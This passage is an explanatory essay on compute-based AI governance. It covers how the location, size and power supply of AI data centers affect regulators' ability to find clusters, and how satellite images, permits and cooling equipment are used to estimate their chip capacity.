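# Data center siting and the feasibility of compute-based AI governance

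## Why the location of AI chips matters for oversight

Compute-based AI governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware used to build and run it. "Compute" means both the processing capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation done with them. Leading AI systems need a great deal of compute, and companies keep the chips in data centers. A government can in principle find the data centers, count the chips, restrict who may buy them and attach legal duties to heavy use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard defense of this approach, and later work usually starts from it.

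How well compute-based oversight works depends partly on where companies build data centers, how large they make them and how they power them. Overseeing a handful of enormous data centers in one country is a different problem from overseeing the same number of chips in fifty smaller buildings across ten countries, whether the overseer is a regulator, an export-control agency, a treaty inspectorate or a few researchers with satellite images.

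### Chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. It combines logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, with fast memory, which supplies the numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

One chip has far too little computing power to train a leading model, so operators network thousands of them into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains public databases on AI hardware, counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. One data center can therefore hold several clusters, and a cluster can also span several data centers.

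Clusters are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single training run takes far more compute than a single copy of the finished model, which Sastry and colleagues thought might need only a few dozen chips, but popular products need a great many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most of the research and training half does not go into the final runs that produce named models, which come after a long process of experiments.

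A large data center may be serving a chatbot, so its existence does not prove that a large training run is taking place. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how one might govern inference (the running of trained models), points out that many small deployments in different places could together use as much compute as a single deployment of one of the most capable current models, without any of them being large enough to detect. An overseer who finds the large sites therefore learns more about who could train a leading model than about who is running one.

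### How to count compute

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the computation used for a job, such as a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures hardware speed. Laws that single out large training runs usually define them by total FLOP, and one threshold lawmakers have used is 10²⁶.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, can perform at most about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, a compact number format common in training. At that peak speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in just under six days. Real clusters run below peak because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of peak, the job would take about 15 days on 100,000 chips and nearly five months on 10,000. Both runs would use the same total FLOP, so an overseer couldn't tell from that total how many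 chips did the work or whether they were in one building or ten.

To compare sites that hold different chips, analysts convert their computing capacity to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines this figure as the total peak 8-bit FLOP/s of a site's chips divided by the peak of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The measure ignores differences in memory, networking and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

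Outside observers can often estimate a data center's electrical capacity more easily than its number of chips. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. The whole facility needs more, mainly for cooling. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts in total. The number of chips can be estimated by dividing IT power by the power each chip draws, including its share of the servers and network around it. With chips rated at 1 kilowatt and the overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for some servers, 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 57,000 chips.

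Megawatts are a poor measure of compute unless one also knows which chips a site uses. The table compares two American sites with one whose figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
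| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |

Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more compute, so an overseer who used power to rank the two sites by compute would get the order wrong.

### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, base their argument partly on the importance of compute. Models tend to improve predictably as developers train them with more of it, and the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. That growth has continued, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

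The other part is that compute is practical to govern, because it has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

- It is detectable. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big, power-hungry buildings.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- It is quantifiable. One can count chips and look up their specifications.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

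Only one person can use a chip at full capacity at a time, whereas a published algorithm can be copied at almost no cost and used by many people at once. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" rates compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. Data and algorithms rate no higher than "medium" on any of these properties. Neither does human talent, which is hard to measure and which governments should be slow to control anyway. Trained models rate "low" on both detectability and quantifiability and can be copied or stolen, which is a reason to intervene before they exist.

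The paper derives three powers from these properties: to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer compute toward some uses and users, and to enforce rules. It also gives reasons for restraint. Monitoring what people compute can expose private or commercial information, and a central authority over compute would hold a lot of power that it could abuse. Some dangerous specialized models need little compute, so a regime aimed at big clusters would miss them.

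According to the paper, compute governance is more effective, all else equal, when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. Long-run trends were expected to weaken all three conditions slowly. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, although the most capable models of the day still go to whoever has the most compute. The need for a large data center depends instead on how companies choose to build and on whether training can be split across distant sites.

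### Which of the four properties depend on location

The location of AI chips matters for oversight mainly because it affects how easily they can be detected. A large data center is easier to spot than a small one, costs more and has fewer lookalikes. In early 2024 the biggest AI clusters drew dozens of megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had more than 100 megawatts. The largest sites have since become much more conspicuous. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The same number of chips in many small buildings would be harder to pick out, and Sastry and colleagues warned in a footnote that training spread over many data centers might undermine their claim that AI clusters are detectable. They added that an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another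 industrial plant, and that finding a building does not reveal what its chips are doing.

A chip's specifications are the same in Texas and in Malaysia, so the capacity of a known set of chips does not depend on where they are. But the compute used in a particular training run is harder to determine when the run used several sites, because someone has to add up the records from each, and the records may belong to different companies.

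For excludability, the number of buildings matters less than who owns the chips and which government can give the owner orders. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five companies operate many sites, but together they can cut off access to most of the chips. However, the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so an overseer who knows who owns a site still has to find out who the customer is.

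The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated wherever the chips end up. The most advanced chips come overwhelmingly from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated as the large technology companies develop their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70 percent of the market and expects that share to fall. But TSMC makes the custom chips too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this concentration in manufacturing is coming to an end. Evidence from China suggests that the end is still some years away. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind until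 at least 2030.

Because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated, an overseer can find out roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not where the chips are now. Owners can resell, move or rent out chips without changing the factory's records.

### Three kinds of dispersion

The term "distributed compute" covers at least three arrangements, and some are much harder to oversee than others.

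The mildest form of dispersal is one owner with several buildings in one region. The buildings share a local grid and usually a permitting authority, and one set of satellite images can cover them all. The main risk is misjudging which buildings belong together. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Data centers with the same owner in the same city also don't necessarily form one cluster. SpaceXAI has two big data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to its competitor Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

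A single owner can also use sites that are far apart for one training run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this multi-site training "distributed" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is one of their examples. They expect it to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Each site can still be huge and easy to see, but an overseer can no longer assume that a site's size limits the size of the run. One organization is still in charge, and it keeps records and can stop the run if a government tells it to.

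In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute hardware in many places, usually over the internet. An overseer may find neither a conspicuous building nor a responsible company. Kryś and colleagues worry in particular that such a system would be hard to shut down, since a peer-to-peer network can reorganize and carry on when some of its members drop out. In mid-2025 every project still relied on a coordinator to some extent, and the models were small, with around 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The startups involved had raised about $145 million, enough to build about 4 megawatts of capacity at the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that Epoch AI assumes. That figure understates what they could do, because they aim to use chips that other people have already bought. Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, gathered some 280,000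 GPUs at its peak, though training a model is a very different workload.

A developer that rents chips from several cloud companies could run one job across all of them, and no company would see the whole job. This allows compute structuring, in which a developer divides a training run so that no part of it reaches a reporting threshold.

### One country or several

Data centers that are far apart can be under the same government, while nearby ones can be under different governments. The American sites in Epoch AI's data are hundreds of kilometers apart, in Texas, Ohio, Virginia and other states, but the federal government has authority over all of them. Johor Bahru in Malaysia, which has one of the five largest sites by IT power, is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, so two buildings a short drive apart could be in different countries.

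The companies that own or use a data center's chips may be based outside the country where it stands. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big American technology companies commonly build abroad and that Chinese companies can rent cloud capacity offshore and use the chips over a network (remote access). A single data center can thus involve a host country, an owner from a second country and a customer from a third. The host can send inspectors or cut the power, and the owner's government can put pressure on the company. The customer's government may have no control over the hardware, and Sastry and colleagues observe that compute located abroad or under foreign control is exposed to espionage and political interference.

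### What an overseer has to do

Before there are any sites to photograph, an overseer has to predict where companies will build large clusters. Once construction begins, the overseer has to find the sites and measure their capacity. It then has to determine which distant data centers work together as one cluster, and how far training can spread over slow links and small sites outside the big companies' own networks.

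The location of AI chips affects what rules can achieve. Lawmakers need compute thresholds that still apply when a developer spreads its hardware across several sites, and export-control agencies have to decide how to treat data centers abroad. To check compliance with either kind of rule, regulators have to establish where the chips are and then inspect those sites to verify what the hardware does. Governments can also use tax breaks, permits and public land to influence where companies build data centers.

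## Predicting where large clusters will be built

A developer usually settles on a site a year or more before the first chips arrive. An overseer who knows what developers look for can use that time to watch the likely regions, ask utilities about unusually large requests for power, and arrange satellite coverage. Predictions based on developers' preferences can narrow the search to certain parts of a country, but not to a particular site.

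### What developers look for

Before the AI boom, data center developers cared most about network access. In a market study, Prince William County (2021), in northern Virginia, called access to high-bandwidth fiber the most critical factor, ahead of electricity, water, skilled workers and incentives. It attributed the growth of neighboring Loudoun County, a data center hub since the 1990s, mainly to the dense fiber there. The people George Mason University (2022) interviewed wanted power and fiber first, with backup routes for both, then cooling water and friendly regulation.

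In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) reviews recent work on site selection and says power is now the dominant constraint, because AI sites often need hundreds of megawatts at short notice. Fiber access is nearly as important. Developers also prefer cool climates, which reduce the energy spent on cooling, and avoid places prone to floods or earthquakes. Droughts have made them more careful about water, but in practice access to power often outweighs that concern. They also look for tax incentives, quick permits and cheap land with room to expand.

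Local opposition is harder to forecast. According to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), state legislators have introduced bans on new data centers, and many cities and towns have enacted moratoriums or resisted projects. The same study estimates that residential electricity prices fell by about 0.4 percent for each 10 percent increase in data center capacity. The common complaint that data centers raise electricity prices may therefore be wrong on average, but a moratorium based on it still stops a project.

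Latency, the delay between sending a request and getting an answer, limits how far a data center can be from its users. Light travels through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center 3,000 kilometers away adds about 30 milliseconds to every round trip. That delay is too long for high-frequency trading and some hospital systems.

Training tolerates much more network delay than inference because no user is waiting. The operator sends in the training data, the chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other for weeks or months, and the operator gets back a finished model. Only the traffic between the chips has to be fast, and in a single-site run it stays on the site. Inference tasks vary more in how much delay they tolerate. A voice assistant needs to reply quickly, but another 30 milliseconds matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to compose an answer,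 and not at all for a job that runs overnight. An overseer should therefore expect some inference to go to remote places too.

### What the location studies found

Pan Fang and Greenstein (2025), in *Where the Cloud Rests*, studied where companies opened data centers in the United States in 2018 and 2019. They used county data on population density, industries and operating costs to predict where two kinds would open: third-party centers, which lease space to many firms, and those of the big cloud providers. Third-party centers opened near their customers. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one third-party center, according to *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?*, a summary by Rice Business, which is part of Pan Fang's university. Cloud providers built in a small number of less densely populated places with cheap power and land,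 and Pan Fang and Greenstein saw little sign that these providers would expand to many more.

These data predate the pandemic and the AI boom, so they can't show how companies choose sites for AI clusters. They do cover earlier siting choices by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which now own a large share of the world's AI chips. If training sites follow the same pattern as cloud data centers, they will be few, large and outside the biggest cities.

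Distance from users seems to have mattered less and less in deciding where data centers are built. *Supply, Demand or Policy Driven?* (Tian, Chellappa and Gomez Martinez, 2025) tracks US counties from 2000 to 2023. Because states introduced tax incentives in different years, the paper uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in new data centers where an incentive had begun with the change where it had not. Land prices, broadband, skilled workers and the presence of IT-intensive industries all influenced where data centers opened. Over time, local demand came to matter less and state tax incentives more, though Rice Business ranks power and network connections above tax breaks.

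Ancona and colleagues mapped 4,283 data centers across the contiguous United States for *Nature Cities*, and NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 percent of them lie in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, with 610 in the Washington area alone. The apparent conflict with Pan Fang and Greenstein comes mostly from definitions. American metropolitan areas consist of whole counties and include a good deal of farmland. Abilene, Texas, home of one of the largest AI sites, is the center of a metropolitan area. The count also gives a small leased building in Chicago the same weight as a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

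Local generating capacity predicted data center locations better than anything else, which is the more useful result for an overseer. Closed coal plants attract developers because their power lines and grid connections remain. A 2022 federal policy singled out certain areas for clean-energy investment after losses such as coal plant closures, and cities that overlap with these "Energy Communities" were twice as likely to have data centers under development. Local water shortages seemed to make less difference.

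Some of that correlation could exist because utilities build power plants in response to data centers. Ma tested this with county data from 2010 to 2024 and found no systematic rise in generating capacity in the years before a county's first data center. The estimate jumps three years afterward, which is about how long a large power plant takes to build, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. Ma concludes that abundant power is not the main thing that draws data centers. That conclusion goes too far, because the test looks at newly added capacity, whereas a developer who moves in next to a closed coal plant is using grid connections that have been there for decades.

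Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, tried to map the places that could still take large sites. The study divides the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagonal cells and labels a cell "hyperscale" if its known data centers may draw at least 20 megawatts in total. Only 40 cells, or 0.9 percent, qualify. (Each must cover roughly 1,800 square kilometers. The paper gives 25, but cells that small would cover barely 1 percent of the country. The slip probably doesn't affect the capacity estimates, because cell size cancels out.)

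Janosov then scores every other cell for its similarity to those 40, once for power infrastructure and once for environment and land, and keeps the lower score. A cool, empty place without transmission lines therefore gets a low score. If developers filled the similar cells as densely as those 40, the country could hold about 24 to 78 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity, including existing capacity. A second method gives 26 to 106 gigawatts.

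This is a sensible starting list of places to watch, but a weak ceiling because it assumes that future sites will look like past ones. The existing hyperscale cells in Janosov's data total only 4.5 to 5 gigawatts. Abilene and New Carlisle, the two American sites compared earlier, together have almost 1.9 gigawatts of IT power, so the sample mostly reflects an older and smaller type of data center. The method also leaves out any future expansion of the grid, and a developer who generates power on site may not need the grid at all.

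Another approach is to start from what each company looks for in a site. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates what drives siting decisions at six firms. In its results, Amazon follows market demand and mature infrastructure across many regions, Microsoft and Oracle follow regulation and tax incentives, Google and Meta look for renewable energy and good network connections, and Apple concentrates on American grids with plenty of renewable power. More than 90 percent of the projected capacity is in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

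These firm-by-firm results deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues gave a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, a collection of company reports, press releases, policy documents and news articles and asked it where each firm would expand. They did not fit a model to the sites that companies had built. A region's probability rises when the documents that mention it are more relevant and more positive in tone, so a company that advertises its wind farms will appear to choose its sites based on wind farms. Tone is scored from −1 to +1, so the formula can produce a negative probability. The six firms also don't include SpaceXAI or the specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips.

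### Waiting for power

The speed of grid connection has become so important because data centers can be built faster than the grid can expand. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites one to two years to build a very large data center and four to eight to build a new transmission line. Developers in Northern Virginia currently wait five to seven years for a connection, and some in the United Kingdom have reported waits of more than a decade.

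Part of the delay is administrative. A large new customer has to join an interconnection queue, in which the grid operator studies each request and decides which grid upgrades are needed. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) points out that grid operators designed this process largely for new power plants, not for enormous customers whose plans may change. Operators struggle to judge when a project will need power, how much it will need and how it will affect reliability. Equipment shortages add to the delay, as manufacturers of transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers have backlogs of several years.

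Building a private gas plant doesn't necessarily help, because quoted waiting times for new gas turbines range from four to seven years, depending on the model.

Developers can also build where power is plentiful and send the work there over fiber. Qu and colleagues modeled this for 149 countries, using more than 240,000 high-voltage lines and cost estimates for over 4,000 regions. If each region relied on expanding its own energy system, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data centers would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving the computation elsewhere would bring more than 95 percent of this delayed capacity online and cut construction costs by 44 to 47 percent. The best destinations in the model are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. Companies won't follow a global cost-minimizing plan, but the result shows that grid delays push them toward places with plentiful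 power, often in another government's jurisdiction.

### What a year of delay costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put a price on the wait. They imagine a training site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs a supply of about 131 megawatts, and place it in each of 4,317 cells across the contiguous United States. In every cell they compare four ways to power it, and require each off-grid design to carry the full load at least 99 percent of the time:

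- a grid connection, at the state's average industrial electricity price
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- off-grid solar panels and batteries with conventional alternating-current (AC) wiring
- off-grid solar panels and batteries with direct-current (DC) wiring throughout

Solar panels produce direct current, batteries store it and chips run on it. An AC layout converts the power to alternating current and back, which wastes some of it and requires expensive inverters. A DC layout can serve the same chips with fewer panels and batteries, and saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, or 18 percent.

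If delay costs nothing, grid power is usually cheapest. Newkirk and colleagues put grid power in Texas at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and DC solar power in West Texas at 27 cents. Off-grid solar is expensive because the panels and batteries must be large enough to power the site through the longest run of cloudy days. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

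The ranking changes once delay has a price. Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar takes two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the region. They value an hour of one chip's time at $2.40, the market rent for an H100. The compute lost while a site waits for power is then:

lost compute = hours of waiting × number of chips × rent per chip-hour

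They add this to the cost of building and running the power supply, convert all future amounts to present values at 7 percent a year, and divide by the electricity delivered:

speed-adjusted cost = present value of (construction + operation + lost compute) ÷ present value of electricity delivered

Delaying 100,000 chips by a year at the West Texas site would forgo about $2.1 billion of compute (8,760 hours × 100,000 chips × $2.40 per chip-hour). The site uses roughly 875 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the average saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour from DC wiring would come to about $80 million a year. DC solar costs 21.5 cents per kilowatt-hour more than the grid, or about $190 million a year. Over the panels' 25-year life, that extra cost has a present value of about $2 billion. A year of lost compute, discounted in the same way, is worth about $1.8 billion, so solar has to arrive a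 little over a year before the grid connection to make up for its more expensive electricity.

In much of the country, alternatives to grid power have a lower speed-adjusted cost than the grid. The grid still has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where a connection takes about three years and industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table gives the share of locations where each option has the lowest speed-adjusted cost.

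| Power supply | Time to build | Cheapest, baseline | Cheapest if gas takes 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | 0% | 0% |
| Gas with diesel backup | about 4 years | almost 0% | 35.2% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | about 15% | 9.2% |

Gas compares poorly in the baseline because places with cheap gas usually have cheap grid power too. If turbines arrive a year sooner, gas becomes the best option in regions with little sun and slow grids, mainly the upper Midwest, the Appalachian Basin and the Pacific Northwest.

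The 85 percent figure is a share of map cells, not of future data centers. An empty cell in Nevada counts as much as a cell in Northern Virginia, but developers won't build evenly across the country. Companies are building a lot in some of the places where the grid is the better option, including Texas.

Newkirk and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay, $2.40 per chip-hour, is also open to dispute. They regard it as a floor, since a company that got less value from a chip would do better to rent it out. But they count the whole rent as lost and don't subtract the cost of the chips. A developer facing a long wait can buy its chips later, so it loses only the profit on those hours. By the paper's calculation, DC solar and the grid break even at $1.61 per chip-hour in the median location. If the true loss is lower than that, the grid is the better choice in at least half of all locations.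 On the other hand, a company racing to train the best model may value a chip-hour at far more than $2.40.

Some of the protective equipment for DC systems is also not yet on the market, and nobody has tested the complete design at more than 100 megawatts. Newkirk and colleagues lacked systematic data on large customers, so they inferred grid waiting times from the queue for new power plants. They also assume that a developer can acquire any amount of land without delay. Their main comparison treats on-site power and the grid as alternatives, although a developer could start on its own generators and connect later. Companies in a hurry have so far used spare grid capacity and rented gas turbines, but Newkirk and colleagues expect these to run out as building continues.

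The study suggests that a developer will pay several times the normal price of electricity to start a year or two earlier, so an overseer who looked for large clusters only where power is cheap would miss some of them. It is weaker evidence of how many companies will build solar-powered sites.

### Large sites where power comes quickly, scattered ones where it does not

Developers are likely to put their largest training sites wherever someone can supply hundreds of megawatts soon. Likely locations on the American grid are regions with low power prices and short waits for a connection, and places where a closed power plant still has a strong grid connection. Off-grid sites are likely to go in the sunny Southwest and, if turbines become easier to get, in areas with cheap gas. Far fewer places can supply a gigawatt than 50 megawatts, so prediction should work best for the largest sites, which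 matter most to overseers.

The type of off-grid power also affects how large a site should be. Gas power gets much cheaper per unit as plants get larger. Newkirk and colleagues find that in eastern Colorado, it costs 15 cents less per kilowatt-hour from plants of a few hundred megawatts than from the smallest plants, while the cost of solar hardly changes with size. A developer that relies on gas therefore has a reason to build one big site, while one that relies on solar could build five smaller ones and pay about the same for electricity.

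The need for land pushes developers of solar-powered data centers toward smaller sites. One of the paper's designs, for 50,000 chips in southern California, has a peak load of 65 megawatts and 447 megawatts of solar panels. At the paper's figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 7.5 square kilometers. A one-gigawatt site with the same design would need around 115 square kilometers, about twice the area of Manhattan. Such a site would be hard to hide, but few developers could acquire that much contiguous land.

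Where it takes a long time to get a large amount of power at one site, a developer can get smaller amounts at several. It might use some of these sites for inference, which often benefits from being near customers, or link them for a single training run, as Kryś and colleagues expect more companies to do. Many more locations can host a site of 50 or 100 megawatts than can host a larger one, and the studies of past siting offer little help in predicting which of them developers will choose.

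An overseer will also get less warning of off-grid solar sites than of grid-connected ones. A grid-connected project can spend years waiting for a connection, and during that time the grid operator knows its location and how much power it has requested, though the developer may later change its plans. An off-grid solar site needs no interconnection study, and under Newkirk and colleagues' assumptions it could be running two years after the developer decides to build it.

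## Finding large sites and measuring their capacity

A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts takes a year or more to build, and anyone who can buy satellite images can follow the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis does this for paying clients, while Epoch AI makes its findings public. Epoch AI's database of AI data centers started in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and now has 99, some of them abroad. Epoch AI works from images, permits and company statements, and publishes its formulas. A government could copy the method and add records that private researchers can't get, such as electricity bills.

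### Finding a site and recognizing it

The search usually starts with a news story, company announcement or social media post that gives a town or county. Analysts then look through satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts found a large patch of freshly cleared land there. They recognized the buildings on it because these matched the ones at an Amazon site in Indiana. When images aren't enough, the analysts use AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address.

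From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by looking for three kinds of equipment together:

- Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls and have no visible fans.
- A substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States it is an open gray lot full of metal frames and transformers, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside a building.

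A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation, which also studies nuclear sites from satellite images, doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings look so generic. The Madison County analysts knew which county to search and what Amazon's buildings look like. Where the press and the permit office publish nothing, an overseer would have to search whole provinces. The federation considers automated searching still mostly conceptual, partly because it would require many example images. Those should become easier to get as databases like Epoch AI's grow.

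Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters per pixel. They are frequent and detailed enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was finished. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimeters per pixel, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. In rainy regions, clouds can delay a usable image.

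Permits supply some of the missing information. An American developer normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly back up only part of their load. Applications can also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Local governments vary in how much of this they put online, and some officials sign secrecy agreements with developers.

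### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the site's power:

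IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

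One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the towers' combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that three gallons per minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so this flow implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

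Dividing IT power by the draw per chip gives the number of chips, but first one has to know which chips are inside. Epoch AI infers this from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It assumes, for example, that a Google site that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of TPU. If a company has disclosed its chips, the calculation can run the other way:

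IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this version more than the cooling model but can rarely use it.

### Stargate Abilene in numbers

The site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, illustrates the method well because it has so many sources. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy.

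Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives the IT power of a building as 103 megawatts, so the ratio of total power to IT power is 1.43, close to the default. The first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which works out to 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or 1.8 kilowatts of server power after dividing by 1.14. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100.

| | One building | Eight buildings |
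| --- | --- | --- |
| Total power | 147 MW | 1,176 MW |
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| AI chips | about 50,000 | about 400,000 |
| Compute | 127,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |

In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, or exactly 103 megawatts per building. Crusoe, the developer, had already published the 103-megawatt figure, so the match shows that two business partners use the same number. The executive's statement is better evidence of when the buildings were ready than of their capacity.

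Images also give clues about timing. In September 2025, cars were parked neatly beside the first building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Epoch AI had no announcement to rely on for the last two buildings. In March 2026, the eighth building looked about as far along as the third had seven months before it opened, so Epoch AI assumed that both of the last two would be running by November 1. A quarter of the site's current total depends on that assumption.

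Forecasts based on construction progress have been more accurate about size than about dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. Epoch's current estimate is 1,475,000. It also expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of total power in February and Abilene to do so in July. Colossus 2 was still well below one gigawatt in early April, and Abilene reached it around November because it needed its seventh building to do so.

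### How accurate the estimates are

According to Epoch AI's own analysis, its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 100 megawatts therefore has a true capacity between about 71 and 140 megawatts in four cases out of five. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, a regulator would need an estimate of about 140 megawatts to be 90 percent sure that a site exceeded 100.

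The cooling model may be less accurate at sites whose owners disclose little. Its results fall between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values Epoch AI collected, but Epoch AI tuned the model using those same values. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Mistaking one type of cooler for another causes even larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

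All of these figures describe capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of it, because of idle time and maintenance.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, since the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract. Epoch AI's results since then suggest Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity. They were right about chips, because no image shows which ones are inside a finished building, and analysts still have to guess from sales records. The federation points out that images taken before the roof goes on can partly help, because the foundations can show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold. An overseer should therefore keep pictures from that stage.

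### Checking what companies announce

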